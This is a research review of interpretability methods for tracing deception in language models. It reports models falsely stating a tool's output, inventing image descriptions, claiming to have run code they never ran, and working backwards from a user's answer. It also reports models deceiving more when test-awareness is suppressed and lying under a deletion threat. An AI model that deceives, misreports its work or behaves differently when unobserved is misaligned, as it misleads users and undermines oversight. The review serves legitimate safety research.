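Features for deception, false information and deliberate errors were active on the tokens after 491. A transformer passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so activity that begins after the number can't have caused it. If an intention to deceive had caused the number, it would have been present by the time the model predicted it, and the graph should include a node for that intention that favours 491 over 492. The schematic has no such node. Anthropic concludes that the false report came from attention to the earlier calculation, not from intentional deception.

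Anthropic used an activation oracle to interpret the later activity. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in residual-stream vectors and describe in words what they represent. This one was an early version of Opus 4.6, and it wrote 256 tokens about each vector. Given the vector at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the oracle described a children's rhyme that probably continued with a rabbit. It also misquoted the line and guessed that the text came from the internet of 2015 to 2020, so the gist of its descriptions is more reliable than the details.

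At the token after 491, the oracle's output described an assistant "attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer" and "about to complete a deceptive response". Anthropic also had Opus 4.6 continue the conversation as the user, and the responses included questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy after writing the number and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading. The model probably represented the mismatch, since the imagined user questioned the number that the tool had not returned. It is less certain that the model represented deception. The right answer to the maths problem was 491, so "a subtly wrong answer" fits only the claim about what the tool returned. Anthropic also gives no comparison with conversations in which the model correctly reported 492, and an imagined user might have asked whether the model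 was sure in those too.

The later features still matter, because a model that registers a false report just after making it can correct itself in the next sentence. If it doesn't, it is making a separate choice to leave an error it already represents, and that choice would be closer to a lie than the number itself. A graph for the token "491" can't show why the model makes that choice. Anthropic also raises a theoretical concern about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. If the model treats its own reports as deceptive, the habit could spread to other forms of deception, though Anthropic has no evidence that it does.

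A single schematic is limited evidence for the benign explanation. It doesn't show edge weights or how much the error nodes contribute, so readers can't tell how much of the preference for 491 the two paths explain, or whether simplifying the graph removed a weaker path. The schematic also doesn't explain why attention to the earlier calculation outweighed attention to the tool's output. A feature representing "this result would look wrong to the user" could have made the heads attend less to the tool's output. QK attributions could test for this effect, which an ordinary attribution graph would not show.

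Anthropic reports no interventions for this case. If its explanation is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature in the user's message should make the model report 492. A simpler test would use a problem the model can't solve without the tool. The model would have no earlier answer to copy, so it should report whatever the tool returns. If it still replaced surprising results, the pattern would need another explanation.

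The graph therefore supports a claim about one episode, in which the model's own calculation probably replaced the tool's result. This explanation does not require a deceptive aim. The wider pattern could have several causes.

### Withholding a secret on request

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) asked which features lead a model to keep a secret. They wrote 100 prompts for Qwen3-4B, each containing a random string and an instruction, worded in various ways, to keep the string hidden. In one, the system prompt gave the word as "xhf2l1jk" and included a statement that it needed to stay hidden, and the user then asked for the word.

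They define deception as deliberately withholding available information because of an explicit instruction, and they counted every answer that did not reveal the string as deceptive. This is much broader than lying, since a model that replies "I can't share that" withholds the string without stating anything false. The task also requires no judgement about what is true, because the model only has to copy the string from the prompt or leave it out.

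To find the relevant features, Lim and colleagues built attribution graphs with ready-made per-layer transcoders. They started from words in the prompt such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential", followed the edges from those words towards the output, and noted features whose labels concerned negation, concealment or secrecy. They then changed each candidate's activation x to

x + 5x = 6x, or x − 5x = −4x

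They turned features up when the model had revealed the string and down when it had withheld the string, and kept the features that flipped the result. To turn a feature down, they reversed its sign and made it four times as strong, rather than just switching it off.

The result was a dictionary of 112 features. Lim and colleagues selected the ten that appeared in the most prompts (55% to 95% of them) and steered all ten together. Then they looked at which of the ten fed into the others in at least 30% of the graphs. "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" each fed into six, compared with an average of 1.6, so they steered these two as a pair and compared them with other pairs.

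| Features steered | Turned down: withheld answers that became revealing | Turned up: revealing answers that became withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most frequent | 100% | 21% |
| "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" | 100% | 17.3% |
| Control pairs, on average | 45.8% | 3.7% |

The downward results are the most impressive. An answer counts as revealing only if it contains the random string, which a model is very unlikely to produce by accident. Lim and colleagues can therefore rule out that steering merely broke the model's output. They can't rule this out for the upward results, because garbled text without the string would count as withholding it.

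Turning the ten features up also made the model reveal the string in 50% of the cases in which it had withheld it, which should not happen if the features simply promote secrecy. At these rates, turning the features up would reduce the total number of withheld answers whenever more than about 30% of answers withhold the string to begin with. The model may keep secrets reliably only while the features stay near their normal strength, so that a large change in either direction interferes with the instruction.

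The control pairs came from the same dictionary, so Lim and colleagues had already selected their features for an ability to flip answers. This makes the pairs a demanding comparison for the claim that the two leading features matter more than the rest. But they can't show that the dictionary as a whole is special, because Lim and colleagues didn't compare its features with unrelated ones that are equally active on the same prompts. Such a comparison could change the conclusion, since even random directions made some of Llama's fabrications honest in Luikham's experiments.

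Lim and colleagues describe the control pairs as all 28 pairs of the other eight common features, although their general procedure was to sample controls from the dictionary. Ranking the leading pair against only 28 controls could not justify the reported p < 0.001, because if all 29 pairs were equivalent, the leading pair would still have a 1-in-29 chance of coming first.

Ranking features by their connections also favours some layers, because a feature in a per-layer transcoder can feed only into features in later layers. "Obscuring information" is in layer 23. Six of the other nine features are in later layers, and it feeds into all of them. "Data privacy", in layer 29, feeds into only one feature, but only one is in a later layer. The steering results for the leading pair are better evidence of its importance.

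Many of the dictionary's features are in the first few layers and have labels such as "secret" or "hidden", as expected from a search that started at those words. Others have labels such as "reveal", "disclosure" and "unveiling", which suggests that the dictionary covers the topic of secrets rather than the act of keeping one. Only two labels mention deception. The dictionary lists several features more than once, so it contains 108 distinct ones. One of the two leading features appears three times, under the labels "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality".

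A plausible explanation is that strong negative steering of these features cancels the effect of the words "needs to stay hidden", so the model answers the user's question as usual. Lim and colleagues conclude that the leading pair is critical to how deceptive the model is. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that features related to secrecy help determine whether Qwen3-4B follows an instruction to withhold a string.

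A researcher could test whether the same features matter for lying by giving the model two strings and telling it to present the wrong one as the secret. A successful lie would contain a specific false answer. If turning the features down made the model give the right string, the features would have some role in false assertion too, though they might only represent the instruction to lie.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that selecting features by hand may have introduced bias, and that they tested only one model, one set of transcoders and one steering strength.

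### Giving a wrong answer on request

*Attribution Graph Analysis of Instructed Deception in Large Language Models*, a student research poster by Azmain at the College of Wooster, studies something closer to lying. Azmain also used Qwen3-4B, but asked it about invented facts involving things such as colours and directions. Each truthful prompt differed from its deceptive counterpart only in having the token "correctly" in place of "incorrectly".

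The pair is well controlled because the one-word change limits the differences between the graphs and the invented facts prevent the model from relying on associations it learned in training. The correct answer presumably has to come from the prompt, so the experiment leaves out the step in which a model recalls a fact from its weights. Its results may not apply to a false answer about a real fact, such as the capital of Australia.

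Azmain built the graphs on Neuronpedia and found ten features, in layers 8 to 14, that appeared in all seven deceptive graphs and in none of the truthful ones. In the deceptive graphs, the part of the prompt that contains the instruction also had about four times as many active nodes, and its outgoing edges had more than ten times the total weight. Azmain infers that instructed deception adds a great deal of computation to truthful answering, without shutting off the model's knowledge of the truth.

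The extra activity may not be specific to deception. "Incorrectly" is a more unusual instruction than "correctly". It also changes the answer, which probably takes more computation than following an instruction to do what the model would do anyway. Like Huan and colleagues' study, this one needs a comparison with an honest instruction that changes the answer, such as one to give the second colour mentioned.

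Three of the ten features have labels related to correctness. They were highly active in the deceptive prompts and completely inactive in the truthful ones. The selection rule largely guarantees this pattern, since it kept only features absent from every truthful graph. However, features that represent correctness would be expected to be active in the truthful prompts, which contain the word "correctly". The features may instead represent error, or the meaning of "incorrectly". They tended to occur together with negation features in layers 9 to 11, which is consistent with "incorrectly" because its meaning combines "not" and "correct".

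Azmain then tested the features by changing them:

- Setting any one of the ten to zero did not make the model answer truthfully.
- Setting all three "correctness" features to zero did not do so either. Suppressing them, separately or together, strengthened the false answer.
- Multiplying all ten features by −2.0 made the model answer truthfully.

Suppressing the "correctness" features gave the most informative of these results. If these features only carried the instruction to answer incorrectly, suppressing them should have weakened the false answer. Azmain interprets them as internal resistance to the instruction, much like the outweighed "correct answer" feature in the invented Sydney graph. The poster doesn't report the size of the effect or how many prompts showed it.

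Azmain argues from these results that correctness-related and suppression-related features are active together and compete, and that only a large change to the whole set reverses the outcome. In this account, the model doesn't first evaluate the answer and then invert it, but Campbell and colleagues' probes suggested that LLaMA-2-70b does invert an earlier estimate of the truth. Both accounts could be right, since the tasks differ and the two models are of very different sizes.

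Azmain selected only features that appeared in all seven graphs, which also makes it hard to rule out an inversion step. Features that evaluate whether a particular colour or direction is right might differ from question to question. The method would then have excluded them, even if every false answer depended on such an evaluation.

Azmain describes the reversal at −2.0 as a sharp transition and infers that the features work collectively, with a threshold. A sudden change in the answer can also result from a gradual change inside the model. Suppose that the logit of the true answer minus that of the false one is −4 when the ten features have their normal strength, and rises steadily to +4 as the multiplier falls from 1 to −2:

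| Multiplier for all ten features | Logit difference | Chance of the true answer over the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −4.0 | 2% |
| 0 (removed) | −1.3 | 21% |
| −0.5 | 0.0 | 50% |
| −2 | 4.0 | 98% |

In this invented example, each equal step in the multiplier on the ten features changes the logits by the same amount. The top answer flips at a multiplier of −0.5 only because the logit difference crosses zero there. Removing all ten features (a multiplier of 0) therefore doesn't restore the true answer, but reversing them does. Measuring the logit difference at many multipliers would show whether the real model has a threshold.

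The poster also reports no test in which ten other features were multiplied by −2.0 for comparison. Such a large change might disrupt the instruction's effect no matter which features were changed. At most, the evidence shows that a group of features associated with the word "incorrectly" can control whether Qwen3-4B gives the false answer, though some of them may favour the true answer. Azmain has not yet shown that these features form a circuit for deception.

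### How far each trace goes

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-4B, secret strings | Qwen3-4B, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Anthropic | Lim and colleagues | Azmain |
| Behaviour | False report of a tool's output | Withholding a string on request | Wrong answer on request |
| Links traced | Working out an answer early; selecting it over the tool's result | Reading the instruction; selecting whether to reveal the string | Reading the instruction; selecting the false answer |
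| Causal test | None reported | Steering of hand-selected features | Setting features to zero; reversing all ten |
| Main weakness | One simplified graph of one episode, with attention unexplained | No false statement required; controls came from the same dictionary | Features may represent the word "incorrectly"; no random controls |

None of these graphs contains a feature that clearly marks a candidate answer as false before the model gives it. In the Opus 4.6 graph, the answers 491 and 492 compete, but no visible feature marks either as correct or incorrect. The features that Azmain labels "correctness" come closest, but they are inactive in the truthful prompts, which makes the label doubtful.

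Lim and colleagues studied the same model as Azmain, so researchers could check whether the features that lead it to withhold a string also lead it to give a wrong answer. If the two sets of features overlapped little, "deception feature" would be a misleading name for the features in either set.

### Signs of knowing dishonesty in later models

For several later models, Anthropic has published readings of internal activity during dishonest answers, without attribution graphs connecting that activity to the output. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) describes an automated investigator, based on Claude, that examined transcripts of concerning behaviour and looked for places where the model's internal activity did not match its stated reasoning. The investigator could read sparse autoencoder features and use the logit lens.

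The most notable pattern was "knowing dishonesty", Anthropic's term for cases where internal activity indicated that the model knew its output was wrong. In one example, a user asked the model to describe an image that was not there, and the model invented a description. Its written reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active during that reasoning. In another example, a "not legitimate" feature was active while the model gave up a correct claim after the user objected. Anthropic notes that such dishonesty is not necessarily strategic.

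In the image example, unlike the Opus 4.6 case, the "missing attachment" feature was active before the model gave its final answer, so it could have influenced that answer. But it may have had no effect, like the signal for invented names that Galeone and colleagues found in Gemma. A researcher could test this by amplifying the feature and checking whether the model then says that there is no image. The "not legitimate" feature is harder to interpret. It might refer to the new answer, the user's objection or the model's own backing down, and only the first would be evidence that the model still represented its original claim as correct.

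Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a similar invented image, this time without written reasoning. The investigator mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which, like an activation oracle, turns internal activity into short descriptions. At several tokens in the answer, these descriptions characterized the model as fabricating. Anthropic warns that these autoencoders can hallucinate. It treats their output as a sign that the model associates its situation with a concept, which doesn't show that the model reasons about the concept or acts on it.

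Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which the model claimed work it had not done. The model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It then reported that one had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. At those words, the autoencoder's output included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session". This reading comes from an early version of the model.

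Timing limits what these two readings can show. Once the model has written "in my runs", its context contains a claim that contradicts the rest of the conversation, and the autoencoder may be detecting that contradiction. Readings from the tokens just before the first invented detail would be better evidence that the model knew beforehand. Even then, a researcher would need an intervention to show that this knowledge affected the answer.

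Anthropic intervened on one possible influence on Opus 4.8's honesty, the model's awareness that it might be in a test. In 200 simulated scenarios, the researchers subtracted directions associated with being tested or monitored, or with behaving differently when observed. Unprompted deception and several other kinds of misbehaviour increased. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but omitted or ignored it in its final response. Subtracting unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, generally had smaller effects of the same kind. The steering also made the model's output worse, so some of the increase may reflect general disruption. The result suggests that awareness of testing makes Opus 4.8 somewhat more honest, but it doesn't show how that awareness leads to any particular answer.

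Mythos 5.1 also shows a behaviour that looks promising for a future graph. On MASK, the honesty test by Ren and colleagues, it contradicted its own stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic attributes this to system prompts that call for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. These cases would suit a graph because the researcher knows what the model believes and the answer is clearly false. However, the model writes in its reasoning that the claim is false, then accepts the request partly because it seems to do little harm. A graph for the first word of the answer might therefore lead back mostly to that reasoning, and the researcher would have to trace how the model came to write it.

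## Tracing a decision made over many reasoning steps

Many models now write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning ends with "I'll go along with Sydney", an attribution graph for the answer would mostly lead back to that sentence. The reason the model wrote the sentence may be much further back.

An earlier reasoning step can affect a later one through the words the model has sampled. It can also affect it through the internal activity at earlier tokens, which attention heads can read at later tokens and which may hold information that isn't in the words.

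Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a word in advance, and that a word it has already sampled can largely determine what it writes next. When Haiku had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the next line. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word of the next line, while changing them at other tokens had no effect. In another test, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. Partway through its first sentence, Haiku still refused in about 30% of continuations. Once it had sampled the name of an ingredient, it almost always kept listing ingredients until the end of the clause or sentence.

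### Three cases of written arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to check whether Haiku's written reasoning matched its computation. They compared three cases in which Haiku writes down an intermediate number.

| Problem | What Haiku writes | What leads to the number in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | The correct root | Features that compute the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | A value it claims to have got from a calculator | No visible calculation, apparently a guess |
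| cos(23423), after the user reports a final answer of 4 | 0.8, which it then multiplies by 5 | The user's "4" and the coming multiplication by 5, which together give 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

Haiku has no calculator and can't work out this cosine directly. In the third case, the graph for 0.8 shows that Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer, although its written reasoning reads like a forward calculation that confirms that answer. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76, so 0.8 would not look obviously wrong. A graph for the final "4" would probably have shown an ordinary multiplication of 0.8 by 5, without the evidence of backwards reasoning.

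Two tests support this reading. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues also varied the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user gave. In the square root problem, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

The evidence that Haiku guessed in the second case is weaker, because the graph shows no calculation but is incomplete. Haiku might, for instance, favour digits that are common in cosines. Lindsey and colleagues also knew what they were looking for in all three cases, and they describe the cases as somewhat artificial. The third graph doesn't show why Haiku used the user's number at all. The researchers conjecture that features related to sycophancy or to using hints play a part, but their graphs can't show this because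 they hold attention fixed.

### A deception rate for every sentence

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, look for the place in a long piece of reasoning where a deceptive outcome becomes likely. They call their method counterfactual localization. They keep the reasoning up to sentence k, let the model continue from there M times, and count how many continuations end in deception:

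R(k) = (number of deceptive continuations) / M

The change from one sentence to the next is

J(k) = R(k) − R(k−1)

They use 50 continuations, so the standard error of each rate is at most 0.071, and that of the difference between two rates is at most about 0.10. They call a jump of more than 0.3, roughly three standard errors, a "commitment juncture".

In an invented example, a user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A continuation counts as deceptive if its final answer is "Sydney".

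| Last sentence kept | "Sydney" in 50 continuations | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.24 | – |
| 1. "The user thinks the capital is Sydney." | 14 | 0.28 | +0.04 |
| 2. "It's actually Canberra." | 5 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| 3. "But they sound sure, and a correction might annoy them." | 13 | 0.26 | +0.16 |
| 4. "I'll go along with Sydney." | 46 | 0.92 | +0.66 |
| 5. "I'll keep it short." | 47 | 0.94 | +0.02 |

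Only sentence 4 passes the threshold. This doesn't mean that the cause of the false answer lies there. The rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after every sentence the model could write next, weighted by their probabilities:

R(k−1) = Σₛ P(s) · R(s)

Suppose that every possible fourth sentence leads to a rate of either 0.92 or 0.08. For the average to be 0.26, the model must write a sentence of the first kind about 21% of the time. The large jump then happened because the model sampled one of those sentences. An account of the mechanism would have to explain why the chance was 21% rather than 2%, and sentence 3 may be part of the reason, even though it falls below the threshold.

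Unlike reading the reasoning, the method doesn't require the model's account of its decision to be accurate, because it relies on what the model goes on to do.

### Five games and four models

Merrill and Srivastava built five settings in which a model can gain by deceiving, though it isn't prompted to. In a card game called Bluff, a player can lie about the cards it plays face down. A maze guide earns money for every instruction, so it gains by prolonging the route. An investment adviser gets the highest commission on the worst product. A used-car seller can conceal a defect, and a job candidate can claim to have a better offer from elsewhere. A program labels each outcome from the full state of the game, so no human judgement is needed.

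They tested three open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each model and setting, they collected 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive pieces of reasoning, 100,000 in all. Testing every sentence would have taken too much computation, so they first searched for the earliest point at which deception became more likely than not, then spent eight rounds narrowing down the interval where its likelihood rose most. They tested about 14 or 15 points in each piece, and the pieces averaged 43 to 70 sentences.

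The share of deceptive pieces of reasoning with a detected jump towards deception ranged from 16% in GPT-OSS-20B to 58% in R1-Distill Qwen-7B. The first jump came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In three of the four models, most deceptive pieces had no detected jump. Deception may already have been likely at the start, or the rate may have risen gradually, and in either case there is no single sentence to explain.

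Where a jump exists, people can usually see it in the text. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers excerpts that ended just before or just after the detected sentence. By majority vote, the workers predicted deception for 26% of the shorter excerpts and 79% of the longer ones. But no consistent set of words marks these sentences across settings. Classifiers trained on the words in four settings barely beat chance in the fifth, with AUROCs of at most 0.544. Classifiers that used the model's internal activity and changes in its attention reached 0.70 to 0.76.

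The labels are assigned mechanically, but they don't clearly identify deception. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that any maze instruction off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide made a mistake. The seller and the candidate choose from a menu that labels the deceptive option with a name such as "CONCEAL_ISSUE". As in Shkolnikov's trading experiments, a model may be using a tactic that the prompt supplied.

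### The heads behind a commitment

To find the components involved, Merrill and Srivastava took a deceptive commitment sentence and an honest continuation of the same earlier text. They ranked attention heads by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients without running every patch separately. With z for a head's output and m for the negative average log probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens, a head's score is

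A = Σⱼ (zⱼ(honest) − zⱼ(deceptive)) · ∂m/∂zⱼ(deceptive)

where j runs over the tokens of the deceptive sentence. Using validation examples from Bluff, they chose the smallest set of top heads that at least halved the typical probability of a token in the sentence. They then tested the same heads on new Bluff examples and on the other settings. The table shows the percentage reduction in that typical probability.

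| Model | Heads patched | Bluff | Other settings | Other settings, random heads | Other settings, activity from unrelated deceptive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6 | 52.8 | 12.6 | 18.7 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5 | 30.7 | 3.1 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4 | 77.3 | 28.8 | 69.1 |

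The transfer from a card game to car sales and investment advice is impressive, and the selected heads clearly matter more than random ones. It is less certain what information those heads carry. In GPT-OSS-20B, copying in activity from unrelated *deceptive* sentences worked almost as well as copying in activity from honest ones, so most of the effect in that model may come from disturbing the sentence.

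The measure also covers only one exact wording. If the typical probability per token halves, the probability of a 20-token sentence falls by a factor of about a million, yet the model could still make the same decision in different words. The patched-in activity comes from an honest continuation of the same text, but activity from any different continuation might make the original wording less likely. A useful control would be to patch in activity from a second deceptive continuation. If that lowered the probability just as much, the heads would be carrying the wording rather than the choice to deceive.

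To measure behaviour instead, Merrill and Srivastava steered R1-Distill Qwen-7B at ten points with high deception rates in each setting. For the first 50 tokens of the continuation, they added the average difference between honest and deceptive activity at the selected heads. The average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. Stronger steering might reduce it further, because the model can commit to deception again after the steering stops. But this reduction is the best estimate so far of how much these heads can change the model's behaviour, and it is much smaller than the patching results suggest.

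### Honest reasoning followed by a false answer

Training a model to reason may itself affect how often it deceives. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports that, in a guessing game, the reasoning versions of two open models misrepresented their actions more often than the ordinary versions did, although the additional training could explain the difference.

In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) studied the internal activity of QwQ-32b, an open reasoning model with 64 layers. Their system prompt said that the model would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would stay in operation if it lied. The model lied in at least 60% of cases in every subject they tested. They measured the differences in activity at the last token between threatening and neutral prompts, and used the direction in which these differences varied most as a "deception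 vector". This vector detected deception with 89% accuracy. However, the test compared threatening prompts with ones that left the model free to lie or be honest, so the vector might have been detecting the threat rather than deception.

Adding the vector in layers 39 to 55 raised the rate of lying from 0% to 40% under the prompt that offered a free choice, and 8% of responses broke the required format. In one example, the model correctly recalled that the answer was no, then reasoned that the user wanted it to lie and answered yes. The vector may therefore work much like an added instruction.

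In some cases, the steered model's reasoning reached an honest conclusion but its answer was still false. The steering changed the internal activity at the reasoning tokens, so the text can look honest while that activity pushes the model towards a lie. Anyone who read only the text would miss the cause. This was an artificial intervention, so it doesn't show that the model reaches false answers this way on its own. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not identify the components that encode deception.

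### Asking the model what influenced it

Asking the model what its answer depended on would take much less work. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report this correctly. They gave a model a question with a user's suggestion and asked it to end its answer by naming any information it had relied on. They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the suggested answer at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model never adopted it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They left out the cases in between.

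Eleven frontier models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 (chance) and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged the user's suggestion in only 1–31% of cases where it had influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two better, acknowledging the suggestion in 55% of cases where it had influenced the answer and 23% where it had not.

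Written reasoning and the final answer can differ here too. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. The model then identified them in its reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the accuracy of its final statement remained at 0.50. Training the final statement directly, on labels from the removal test, raised its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Among answers that agreed with the user, where agreement alone can't show whether a suggestion was influential, accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

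The improvement depended on what the training covered. A version trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Even with broader training, the model hardly improved at reporting answers planted in its system prompt. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. A model could learn to predict which questions it finds hard enough for a suggestion to influence its answer, without access to the computation that produced that answer.

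Even a perfect report of this kind would only show what influenced the answer. In the cosine problem, it would show that Haiku depended on the user's 4, but not that Haiku divided 4 by 5. The removal test also does not detect information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

### Joining sentences to features

Researchers can find some of the sentences that make deception likely and can map the features behind a single token, but they have not yet combined the two to trace one deceptive decision. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate attribution graph for each reasoning step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens and builds a compact graph for each sentence. Graphs like these treat earlier reasoning as input tokens,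 so a researcher would still have to link each graph to the ones before it.

Sampling makes this hard. Edges within a graph are linear, but a sampled word either appears or it doesn't. The formula for averaging deception rates suggests a way across this gap. In the Sydney example, suppose that suppressing a feature at the end of sentence 3 lowers the chance of a sentence like "I'll go along with Sydney" from 21% to 10%. If the rates after each kind of sentence stay the same, the deception rate falls from 0.26 to

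0.10 × 0.92 + 0.90 × 0.08 ≈ 0.16

An attribution graph could suggest which feature to suppress, and resampling would give the rates of 0.92 and 0.08. But suppressing the feature may change those rates, because the altered activity can also directly affect the computation at later tokens. The researcher would have to resample with the feature suppressed.

Making a graph for every token in a piece of reasoning would take roughly 20 to 40 hours. R1-Distill Qwen-14B wrote an average of 65 sentences of about 14 words, or perhaps 1,200 tokens, and Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two per graph for a model of that size. Labelling the graphs automatically would cost another $60 to $720 at the prices that Patel and colleagues report. For a single commitment sentence of about 18 tokens, the graphs would take 18 to 36 minutes and cost between $1 and $11 to label. Finding that sentence is also practical.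 Merrill and Srivastava used 24 GPUs for about six weeks, or roughly 15 minutes of GPU time for each piece of reasoning.

Testing the features would take more computation. Merrill and Srivastava's continuations averaged about 970 tokens. Estimating the rates after 20 possible next sentences, with 50 continuations each, would take about a million tokens. Explaining one sentence of reasoning by repeating this for each of 50 features would take about 50 million.

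These figures probably understate how much computation the graphs need, because longer texts have more active features. Ameisen and colleagues report 235 active features per token for Haiku, so 1,200 tokens would have about 280,000. Searches like those in *circuit-tracer* follow only the few thousand most influential features, so they could miss a weak influence from early in the reasoning. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar problem in tracing circuits in image generators, and rejects running a backward pass for every feature as infeasible.

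Interpreting that many graphs by hand would not be feasible. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole description, grouping features by what activates them and what they affect. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that elicits harmful advice, and steering those groups changed the behaviour. A similar system could compare graphs from many commitment sentences and look for features that recur when the wording changes. It would still need a suitable target, such as the difference in log probability between a deceptive sentence and an honest one that could follow the same text.

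## Testing a traced circuit and measuring what it misses

Rankings of attention heads, attribution graphs and searches through written reasoning all produce candidate circuits. A candidate might be, for example, a small set of heads thought to make a model agree with users who name the wrong capital. To find out whether a candidate causes a false answer, a researcher has to intervene in the original model.

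### From necessity to general ability

If the circuit is necessary, removing it should stop the model from giving the false answer. The researcher also has to check what the model says instead, because a model that switches from "Sydney" to "Melbourne" is still wrong about Australia's capital. This table uses invented figures to show how often a model names the correct capital after a researcher removes one of four candidate circuits.

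| Removed | User names the wrong city | User names the right city | No opinion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 99% | 98% | – |
| Circuit A | 94% | 98% | 98% | A carries the user's opinion |
| Circuit B | 90% | 45% | 97% | Without B, the model contradicts users |
| Circuit C | 22% | 24% | 21% | The model needs C to name any capital |
| Circuit D | 21% | 99% | 98% | D is irrelevant, or other components replace it |

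Only circuit A behaves as claimed. Circuit B would look almost as good to a researcher who tested only users' mistakes.

The result can also depend on how the researcher removes, or ablates, the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method can greatly alter measures of how well a circuit explains a behaviour. A result is more reliable if it holds whether the researcher replaces the circuit's activity with zeros, averages or activity from another prompt.

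A circuit is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. To test this, a researcher can replace every other component's output with an average, or copy the circuit's activity from a run in which the model agrees with the user into one in which it doesn't. The circuit fails the test if the model still gives the correct answer.

A sufficiency test can be too easy, because a late component that only writes "Sydney" would pass. Using two different questions makes the test harder. Suppose the model agrees with a user who says that the capital of France is Lyon, but answers "Canberra" to a user who says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The researcher copies the circuit's activity from the French conversation into the Australian one. The model should then answer "Sydney" if the circuit carries the decision to agree, or "Lyon" if it carries only the chosen answer.

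Changing matched random components should not produce either effect. There should be as many of them as in the circuit, from the same layers and about equally active, and the researcher has to change them by the same amount. If they work as well as the circuit, the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in general. Comparing the circuit with only three random sets is weak evidence, because a circuit no better than random would still outperform all three a quarter of the time.

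The effect should also hold for wordings and facts that weren't used to find the circuit. A typical failure is a circuit that works for only one way of asking. Campbell and colleagues' 46 heads, for example, worked well under a second lying prompt but poorly on some topics when the prompt asked the model to manipulate its user.

Finally, testing the circuit should leave the model's general ability intact. The researcher can measure the model's accuracy on unrelated questions, its prediction loss on ordinary text and its ability to follow harmless instructions, such as answering in French. If the model no longer follows such instructions, the circuit probably carries instructions in general.

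### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a component, it can appear useless because other components compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less after a removal. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off components during training and might have explained the compensation.

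An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Let D again be the logit of "Sydney" minus the logit of "Canberra", and suppose it is 1.5 this time.

| Component | Contribution to D, normally | Contribution to D, without head A |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | +0.3 | +1.4 |
| Late MLP | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | +1.5 | +1.2 |

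Head A contributes 2.0 to D directly, but removing it lowers D by only 0.3, so the model still answers "Sydney". The other components make up for 85% of the loss.

To detect this, the researcher can remove head A while holding head B and the MLP at their original values. D then falls to −0.5, and "Canberra" becomes the more likely answer. This shows that head A normally contributes much of D, although the intervention puts the model in a state that would not arise by itself. The researcher can also remove heads A and B together. If the false answer disappears only when both are removed, both belong in the circuit.

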